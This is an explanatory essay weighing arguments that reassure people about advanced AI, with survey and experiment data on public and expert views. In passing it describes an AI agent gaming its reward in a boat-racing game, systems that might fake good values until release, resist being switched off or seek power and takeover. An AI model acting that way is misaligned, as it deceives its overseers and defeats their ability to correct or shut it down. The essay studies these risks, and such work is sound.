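# Arguments that reassure people about advanced AI: how persuasive they are and whether they are sound

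## What must an argument show to justify not worrying about advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether it would endanger humanity. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hadshar, 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*). Many people hear such warnings and stay calm, often for a reason that fits in a sentence, such as "It's only statistics," "If it goes wrong, we'll switch it off," or "God won't let a machine finish us off."

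Each of these is a reassurance argument, meaning one that concludes there is little or no need to worry about advanced AI. Whether such an argument calms people is a separate question from whether it is sound. Its persuasive effect is how much it changes the beliefs or concern of people who encounter it. The best way to measure this is to show the argument to people picked at random and compare them with people who did not see it. Asking people why they are calm is less reliable, because the reason they give may not be what caused their view. For example, someone who is calm by temperament can think of the off switch only after a pollster asks for a reason.

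An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "AI is only statistics, so it is harmless" is not valid, because its premise is not about harm. Adding the premise "nothing that works by statistics can do serious harm" makes the argument valid, but its soundness then depends mainly on whether that premise is true. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three objections common in the press this way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and noted that scholars had rarely done so.

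"Worry" is also ambiguous. It can mean a feeling, such as dread, or a judgement that a problem deserves money, research and perhaps laws. A person can have one without the other, as when a homeowner buys fire insurance without lying awake over fires. Soothing the feeling may help a frightened person and still leave the judgement unchanged, but a reassurance argument has to address the judgement.

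### The case for concern as a chain

There are several published versions of the case for concern. Hadshar's has four parts, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. A compressed version in plain words runs:

1. Capability: developers build advanced AI.
2. Misalignment: some of it pursues goals that nobody intended.
3. Failed correction: people do not notice this, or do not fix it in time.
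4. Severity: the result is severe and lasting.

The AI systems most people know are language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to be useful. The chain mainly concerns AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using software. Developers can build an agent around a language model.

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market but loses it. If it was aiming at profit and misjudged a share price, it was incompetent but not misaligned. A real case of misalignment comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and gave it points for hitting targets along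 the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and collected points without finishing the race. Hadshar counts this as a failure of the goal the designers wrote down, since the agent scored very well.

Misalignment can be too slight to matter. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system which slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. So the misalignment link requires goals that are wrong enough to matter, in a system able to act on them.

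Why would a system with an odd goal resist correction, or do lasting damage? The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A system that no longer runs cannot finish its task, whatever the task is. (Thorstad argues that nobody has established the thesis in the strong form that a catastrophe requires.)

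The worst outcome in the severity link is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate treat "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposed restricting "existential" to extinction. A stricter definition covers fewer outcomes, so it lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't believe AI will cause extinction may still have reason to worry about a very large disaster.

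Even a perfect argument about the machine's goals would address only part of the risk, because people can also use AI to do harm. Misuse requires no misalignment, since the system does what its user intends. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took a system designed to find medicines and got it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts malicious use in one category and malfunctions, including loss of control, in another, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, thought that the deliberate design of malevolent AI was the strongest reply to sceptics, since nothing could be done to stop it. This goes too far, because people can restrict access to dangerous tools and catch some of those who abuse them, and the possibility of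 malice doesn't show how much damage it would do.

Here is where the common reassurances fall.

| Reassurance | What it denies | Does it cover misuse as well? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It's only statistics" | Capability or misalignment | Only if AI stays weak |
| "It has no feelings or desires" | Misalignment | No, the user supplies the desire |
| "We can switch it off" | Failed correction | Only if someone willing to switch it off can reach the switch |
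| "God or nature won't allow it" | Severity | Yes |
| "Hype always fades" or "it's too far off" | Capability, at least for now | Yes, while AI stays weak |
| "Companies, experts and governments are handling it" | Failed correction | Partly |
| "It distracts from present harms" | No link | No |

Unlike the others, the distraction argument is directly about priorities. A person could accept the whole chain as fairly likely and still hold that present harms should come first.

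Another problem with "they're handling it" is that it might justify one person in leaving the matter to others, but it cannot justify everyone in doing so. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive into four: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Only the scientific barrier requires almost no effort from anyone. A ban happens only if enough people worry to pass it, and monitoring exists only if somebody pays for it, so any argument that relies on either has the same problem.

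Earlier catalogues sorted the objections differently. Yampolskiy's has six categories (priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous), with "We can Always just Turn it Off" among thirteen technical objections. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) regrouped the objections by type of mistaken thinking, under headings such as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". It also separates denialists, who dismiss the dangers, from sceptics, who accept some danger and doubt its extent. Both catalogues are useful lists of objections but weak tests of them, because a scheme that classifies every objection by its error has no category for a correct one.

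### How far one argument has to push

For illustration, if each of the four links had a 50% chance of holding, given that the links before it hold, the chance that all four hold would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

The "given that" means the chance of failed correction has to be estimated for a world that already contains very capable systems with the wrong goals, not for software in general. Some of those systems may be good at concealing their goals.

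Suppose someone would ignore a risk below 0.1% and has one argument against one link. The probabilities of the other three links multiply to 12.5%, so the argument has to lower the probability of its link to below 0.8% (0.001 ÷ 0.125) to bring the total under 0.1%. For "we can switch it off", people would have to succeed more than 99 times in 100 in situations where capable AI had already gone wrong. A good argument that showed success was 90% likely would still leave a risk of 1.25%.

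Several modest arguments together can bring the product of the probabilities below 0.1%, even if none of them could alone. This happens if, for example, the probability of every link drops from 50% to just under 18%. It works only when the arguments bear on different links. Three reasons for thinking that AI will stay weak all bear on the same link, and they probably share their evidence.

Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objected in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes that doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of if-then steps, and that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". That is correct for a single chain of steps, but only if a step actually fails. A reason to think that a step might fail only makes the chain less likely.

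Nobody measured those 50% figures, and the result depends on how many steps the story is divided into. Eight steps at 50% each give 0.4%, while two give 25%. Carlsmith lists this among the biases of the method, along with the difficulty of imagining that the earlier premises have come true. He gave his own first four premises 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%, and all six gave roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. About a year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. A revision that large suggests the estimate should be read as his opinion at the time, which is how he presented it.

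Cappelen and colleagues also arrive at 6.25%, by giving each of their four survival stories a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it fail. The risk falls to 0.01% if each story gets a 90% chance and rises to about 66% if each gets 10%. They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, and that the strong optimist is overconfident. That result depends on their objections to each story as well as the multiplication, so a reader who finds the scientific barrier very likely will reach a different conclusion.

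Separate routes to harm also add to the total. In the simplest formula in *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a disaster occurs if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. If misuse adds an independent 2% risk, a figure invented for illustration, the total becomes 1 − (0.9375 × 0.98), or about 8.1%. An argument that lowers the probability of the misalignment chain to 0.1% still leaves a total of about 2.1%. The same arithmetic can also exaggerate the risk, because listing enough routes and slightly overestimating each one makes disaster look almost certain.

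The 0.1% figure is also a choice. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. People disagree about whether to set priorities by expected deaths, and facts about AI won't settle that disagreement.

### What a failed reassurance leaves open

Refuting a reassurance does not establish the danger. Suppose somebody proved that no off switch could ever work and that nothing else would correct the system in time. In the example, the probability of failed correction would rise from 50% to 100%, and the total probability would rise from 6.25% to 12.5%, because the proof would not change the support for the other links.

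In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace finds gaps in each of the three steps of the basic case that AI poses an existential risk. The steps are that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that such systems could take control of the future. Grace writes for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and her list is useful partly because she takes the danger seriously.

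On goal-directedness, she distinguishes a system that maximises some quantity regardless of the consequences from one that merely tends to bring about a result. An AI could plan strategically to raise Walmart's profits without wanting to use the whole universe for that purpose. Buyers may even prefer the second kind if the first is hard to handle. She also imagined an economy with little demand for systems that try to bring about outcomes, but that scenario is now out of date because companies sell AI agents as ordinary products.

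She argues that an AI's goals might not be far enough from human values to be dangerous. People differ in their values and mostly survive one another, and an AI that learned its values from human examples might fall within that range, much as image generators learn to draw faces and almost never leave out the nose. She acknowledges an exception, since a system that understood its situation and faked good values until its release could have almost any goal. Short-term goals would also help, because a system that aims only to win its current chess game has no reason to gather resources over a long period.

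Grace's doubts about an AI takeover start from the observation that human power is mostly collective. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person might lack money, legal rights and anyone's trust, and would face people who had AI tools of their own. Seizing the world would also take enormous effort and be an indirect way to achieve most goals. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which partly weakens the argument.

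Her last objection restates the case for AI danger with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, those goals do not match human welfare, and they can do things no individual can. They cause real trouble but have not ended the world. So the original case either proves too much or depends on some difference between corporations and AI. She mentions an obvious one, which is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them somewhat. Anyone who argues that AI is dangerous must still include that difference in the premises and defend it.

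Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how one would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". She acknowledged that some of the gaps she identified could probably be filled. A year later, Hadshar called the evidence on misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". More recently, Jascha Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026).

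Findings like these count against being sure of disaster more than they support being sure of safety. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that earlier work by Thorstad and another critic, J. Dmitri Gallow, finds a lack of support for the claim that AI agents will seek power, but doesn't offer a comprehensive argument against it. Lowering a link's probability to 0.8% requires an argument against that link, not just a lack of support for it.

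## What reasons do unworried people give?

About a quarter of American adults say they are not worried that AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 11% said they were not concerned at all, 14% not so concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 38% very concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, September 30, 2026).

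That wording makes it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Earlier in 2026, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not concerned, while 41% were. This question used the stronger phrase "will cause the end" instead of "could potentially threaten", and asked about "a technology" without mentioning AI. Either difference could explain the gap between 25% and 45%, as could events between the two polls.

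Naming a particular cause seems to raise concern. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, but 46% were concerned about extinction caused by AI and 66% about extinction caused by nuclear weapons. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it.

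Another poll from September 2026, by AP-NORC, asked about the speed of AI development rather than its danger. AP-NORC is a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. Of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 27% at about the right speed (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The 35% who gave the last two answers can't all be counted as unworried, because a person who takes extinction seriously may think the current pace leaves enough time. Nor does "too fast" necessarily indicate worry about extinction, since a person who never thinks about it may well give that answer out of fear for their job.

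Enthusiasm about AI is much rarer than calm. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. The share of positive views depended heavily on the answers available. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June 2026, 37% chose it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% chose good.

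### Why some people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

Polls like these measure how many people are unworried, but not why. The most detailed data on their reasons come from a 2023 Rethink Priorities study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is the nonprofit behind the May 2023 expert statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

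The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why. The 342 who disagreed had a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight the sample to match the US population. Lance Bush sorted their explanations into themes, and David Moss reviewed the sorting and coded the comments again. A comment could count under several themes. Bush and Moss coded only what respondents explicitly said, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

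| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people | What such comments held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | War, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI will not wipe people out |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | AI is not dangerous now, or will not be soon |
| Under our control | 8.8% | 30 | AI does only what people program or allow it to do |
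| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | AI can improve people's lives |
| Not capable | 5% | 17 | AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI has no body |

These are shares of the people who disagreed, not of the whole sample. The 30 people who cited human control were under 3% of that sample.

The statement's wording may explain much of the top answer's popularity. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, so a reader who thinks that AI is dangerous but less so than nuclear war has a reason to disagree. Many comments made this comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one respondent wrote, and another said that AI wasn't inherently good but that it was unfair to put it on the scale of large world crises. Rethink Priorities points out that "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI matters as much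 as the other risks, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere on the list of priorities. Someone could therefore accept the last reading while disagreeing that AI matters as much as the other risks.

The comparison can't explain all of it, though. Respondents often brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. And in YouGov's April 2023 poll, which didn't show people the statement, more were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic or climate change than from AI. Researchers could test how much the wording contributed by showing some people the statement without the comparison, the kind of experiment Rethink Priorities recommends.

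Newer evidence suggests that giving AI a low priority is common even among people who think it could be deadly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents both considered extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is an unfair description of this group, since a voter can care about more than two issues.

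The reason "not extinction" (23.4%) is less informative than its share suggests, because it mostly restates the disagreement. Some people in this group were worried about other things, and one thought that governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system.

"Not yet" is an incomplete reason. Many respondents concluded from the weakness of current AI that nobody needs to worry now. Rethink Priorities notes that this follows only with extra premises, for instance that AI will stay weak for a long time, or that people could solve the problem quickly once it appeared. The respondents may have believed these things but left them out of a short comment. The most common pairing of themes was "not yet" with "other priorities", and 7.9% of the group mentioned both.

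The comments about control were more varied. Most held that AI is inherently under human control because people program it, while fewer relied on regulation. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why people couldn't just shut off the computer it was running on. The "benefits" comments were the most mixed. One person in that group wrote that AI has damaging power and needs controlling "like nuclear weapons", which is so close to the statement itself that rejecting the statement is a poor test of being unworried.

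Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers found this while exploring the data and said that larger studies should confirm it. A different sample might well have given different reasons, since even agreement with the statement varied widely between groups. In Rethink Priorities' own earlier survey, 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 70% agreement in a national poll of voters in July 2023 and about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

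No newer survey appears to have categorized the public's reasons for not worrying in the same way. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorted the fears and hopes of 330 Americans, 49 of whom mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable, but hoping that AI will improve medicine is not a reason to think it is safe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) categorized the arguments of individual speakers in the debate, two of whom traced the fear to fiction and culture. Neither study can show whether the 2023 percentages still hold. "Not yet" has probably aged worst of the themes. One person who gave it complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message.

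### Which reassurances AI experts accept

People who work on AI have had more time to think about these arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and estimated a response rate of about 10%. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted doctoral students, some of his professional contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where he was a fellow.

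Field based the statements in his survey on 42 interviews with AI experts conducted by another researcher, Vael Gates. He used the language model Claude to extract the experts' objections to the case for concern, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

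| Statement | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
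| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 35% of Field's respondents who trusted the off switch can't be compared directly with the 8.8% in the 2023 study who mentioned control. Field's respondents only had to agree with a sentence, while people in the 2023 study had to think of a reason and type it. Far more people will accept an argument when they see it than will come up with it unprompted, so the gap doesn't show that experts find this argument four times as convincing as the public does.

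Some of the experts also held views that seem to conflict. If 42% thought that AGI was too far away to worry about and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, then at least 19% must have agreed with both (42 + 77 − 100), assuming the same people answered both questions. The two views can be consistent, because someone who thinks AGI is far away can still worry about catastrophes from weaker AI or from people who misuse it. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

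Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would work. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to be concerned. Views on when AGI should be built divided the same way. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

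The clusters may form because people start with a general attitude to AI and pick up whatever arguments suit it. But the beliefs are also reasonably linked, since a tool with no goals of its own has no motive to resist being turned off. Either way, someone who gives both reasons may be relying on a single assumption, that AI is ordinary software, and both reasons weaken if that assumption is wrong.

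### Does calm come from not knowing the arguments?

Field's respondents knew machine learning much better than the literature on AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which understates their knowledge. Those who knew the safety terms were somewhat less likely to accept the reassurances. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated.

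Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be true of some people, but the correlation of −0.23 is weak evidence for it, because it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The 15% figure is also based on very few people. Only 23% of the sample, or about 26 experts, knew scalable oversight that well, and 15% of 26 is about four.

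The cause could also run the other way, since an engineer who finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about it than one who finds it silly. Recruitment may have added to the effect, because Field deliberately included safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks. Only about ten took part, but their answers were so far from everyone else's that they could account for much of a weak correlation.

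People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a large part of what the term covers.

The correlation between being unworried and being unfamiliar with safety research doesn't show that ignorance explains people's calm. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could just as well say that worried people worry because they don't know enough engineering, which wouldn't follow from a correlation either.

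Studies of the general public don't show that knowledge of AI makes people worry. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 and found practically no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were (a rank correlation of −0.06). This doesn't directly contradict Field, because the survey asked about knowledge of AI in general, people rated themselves, and only ten participants claimed to be experts. YouGov's 2023 poll is evidence against the idea that experience with AI calms people: 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of that gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and over.

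Field did run an experiment that bears on the question. Survey software assigned each expert at random to one of four short readings, and the experts rated the nine statements before and afterwards. Three of the readings were warnings:

- an excerpt about the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies
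- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future

The fourth reading, included for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. If the experts were calm because they had not heard the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Their concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

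The experiment was too small to show that the two worldviews are robust, which is how Field interprets the small shifts. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and in groups that small only a large change would stand out from chance. A few minutes of reading is also a weak treatment for people who may have held their views for years. Because the texts were warnings, the results do not show whether a reassuring text would have made anyone calmer. Larger experiments have since tested both kinds of message.

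### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

The 2023 comments have a similar limitation. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the reasons people typed may not be what led them to their view. People may also have several reasons, any one of which would be enough to keep them unworried. Someone who writes that AI can't hurt anyone without a body might accept that a system could hire people to act for it, and still be just as calm because the whole idea sounds like a film.

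Some evidence suggests that broader attitudes influence the answers. Travis M. asked about 16 worries, including plagiarism, job losses, armed drones and superintelligence, and found that people who were more concerned about one tended to be more concerned about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. This may partly reflect how people use rating scales, since some give high numbers to everything. But it fits the idea that many people have a general level of worry about AI and find particular reasons for it when asked, and unworried people could be finding reasons for their calm in the same way.

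Politics is probably another influence on whether people worry about AI, though few would give it as a reason in a survey. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Both groups saw the same progress in AI, so the technology alone can't explain why concern rose only among liberals. Perhaps the two groups followed different news and politicians. This doesn't show that either group is wrong, because people can reach a correct view by following others.

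Some people may have no reason at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that psychological factors help explain why prominent warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. Jain suggests that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. A person in that position hasn't accepted any argument for calm, so refuting one wouldn't address why they are unworried.

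Several well-known reassurances hardly appear in the 2023 data. "It's only statistics" has no theme of its own, although one respondent came close by writing that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. The claim that hype always fades is almost absent too. The closest response came from someone who recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noted that, 39 years later, it hadn't. Few people said that the companies had things under control, and they would probably be less likely to say so now, given that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll.

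Divine protection is not among the themes. The coders created a category for just two comments about AI having no body, so they would probably have created one for God if more than a couple of people had mentioned Him. The belief may not be rare, though, since the sample was young and recruited online, the question was about global priorities, and some religious people may not offer a theological reason in a survey. But faith does not seem to make Americans noticeably calmer about AI in general. In Travis M.'s study, how religious participants were did not predict their concern, and those who described themselves as more spiritual were very slightly more worried. In a 2023 YouGov survey about possible causes of human extinction, 62% of respondents thought "an act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, though some may have taken the phrase to mean a natural disaster.

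## Do reassuring arguments lower people's worry?

Reassuring arguments probably lower worry a little in some people, though the evidence is thin. Most researchers who study persuasion about AI have tested warnings, and no published experiment appears to compare the main reassuring arguments directly. The closest evidence comes from a small poll in which rebuttals appeared below the warnings and a large experiment on optimism about AI and jobs.

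### What a good test needs

To test whether "we can switch it off" calms people, a researcher has to assign people at random to read the argument, because those who choose a reassuring article may have been calm already. The other participants should read something too, ideally of the same length and on another subject, since answering questions about AI may itself change how worried people feel.

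Measuring people's worry both before and after they read an argument shows whose worry rose and whose fell. But people who are asked twice may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A follow-up some weeks later is also important, because an argument that calms people for only ten minutes is unlikely to affect how they vote.

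Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an early experiment close to this design. The blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays warned about AI, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Only half the readers answered his questions beforehand, so he could check whether doing so affected their later answers, and it didn't. Concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

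The participants already liked Alexander's writing, though, and more than a third of them skipped the follow-up. One commenter objected that readers could tell the warnings from the placebo and may have reported more concern out of politeness. A test of a reassuring text would have the same problem, since a polite reader would report feeling calmer.

When a text seems to have no effect, a test also needs some way to show that its questionnaire could have detected one. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 of their 815 participants articles about severe dangers from AI. Those articles shifted people's views substantially, so the questionnaire could detect a change. This makes the study's main finding more informative: replacing humanlike descriptions of AI with machine-like ones had little effect. Field's reading test with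 AI experts, which found no clear effect, had no such check.

Lopsided answer options can also bias a result. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 people one of four short texts arguing that AI is dangerous and asked whether it had changed their concern. 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less concerned, but the form offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned". Wilson also had no neutral text for comparison, and a fifth of the participants were friends and relatives.

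### Warnings with rebuttals attached

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again.

In the first round, each argument had counterarguments printed below it. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. This puzzled the pollsters, because many who lowered their estimate had called the argument for danger fairly compelling. They suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop, so they removed them. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points).

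If each of the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7, in either direction, about once in 80 tries (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.013). This test ignores the 12 people who didn't move.

So more people probably did move down than up, but the sign test can't show that the counterarguments were the reason. A comparison between rounds is more relevant. Of the people who moved, 25% went up when counterarguments were present and about 57% when they were absent. That is a big difference, but AI Impacts did not assign people to rounds at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The pollsters also proposed the counterarguments as an explanation after seeing the odd result, and they call the poll "small and scrappy". No group read the counterarguments alone, so the poll can't show whether they would calm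 someone who had not just read a warning.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked ninth at raising their estimates of the danger, ahead of two real arguments. Perhaps respondents were judging the claim about music itself, which is plausible. Asking people how compelling an argument is seems to be a poor way to find out whether it changes their minds. For example, one participant gave an argument four out of five but cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero.

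The answer format mattered too. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. One of the pollsters suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Switching from a text box to buttons halfway through a study could therefore make people look calmer even if their views hadn't changed.

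The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. A likely explanation, suggested by a reader of the AI Impacts post, is that the text gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates. The average respondent had started at 24% and the median one at 11%, so many of them probably found the experts' figure reassuring.

### Audiences who heard a warning

At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, the audience's estimates of the risk went up, even though they also heard objections to the argument that AI is dangerous. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, asking, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn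 from human data. Audience members asked questions afterward.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who answered a survey both before and after an event where Soares spoke. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 giving the same answer. Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

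| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because more of what they heard was new to them. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard many unfamiliar arguments may have concluded that they had known little beforehand. The experts were self-described, and the 20% of them who moved down were two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance of both moving down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate objections like the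 one about language models, but with only two people, the result could easily be due to chance.

The audience was also unusual, in that 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of those present are missing from the results, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had come to hear.

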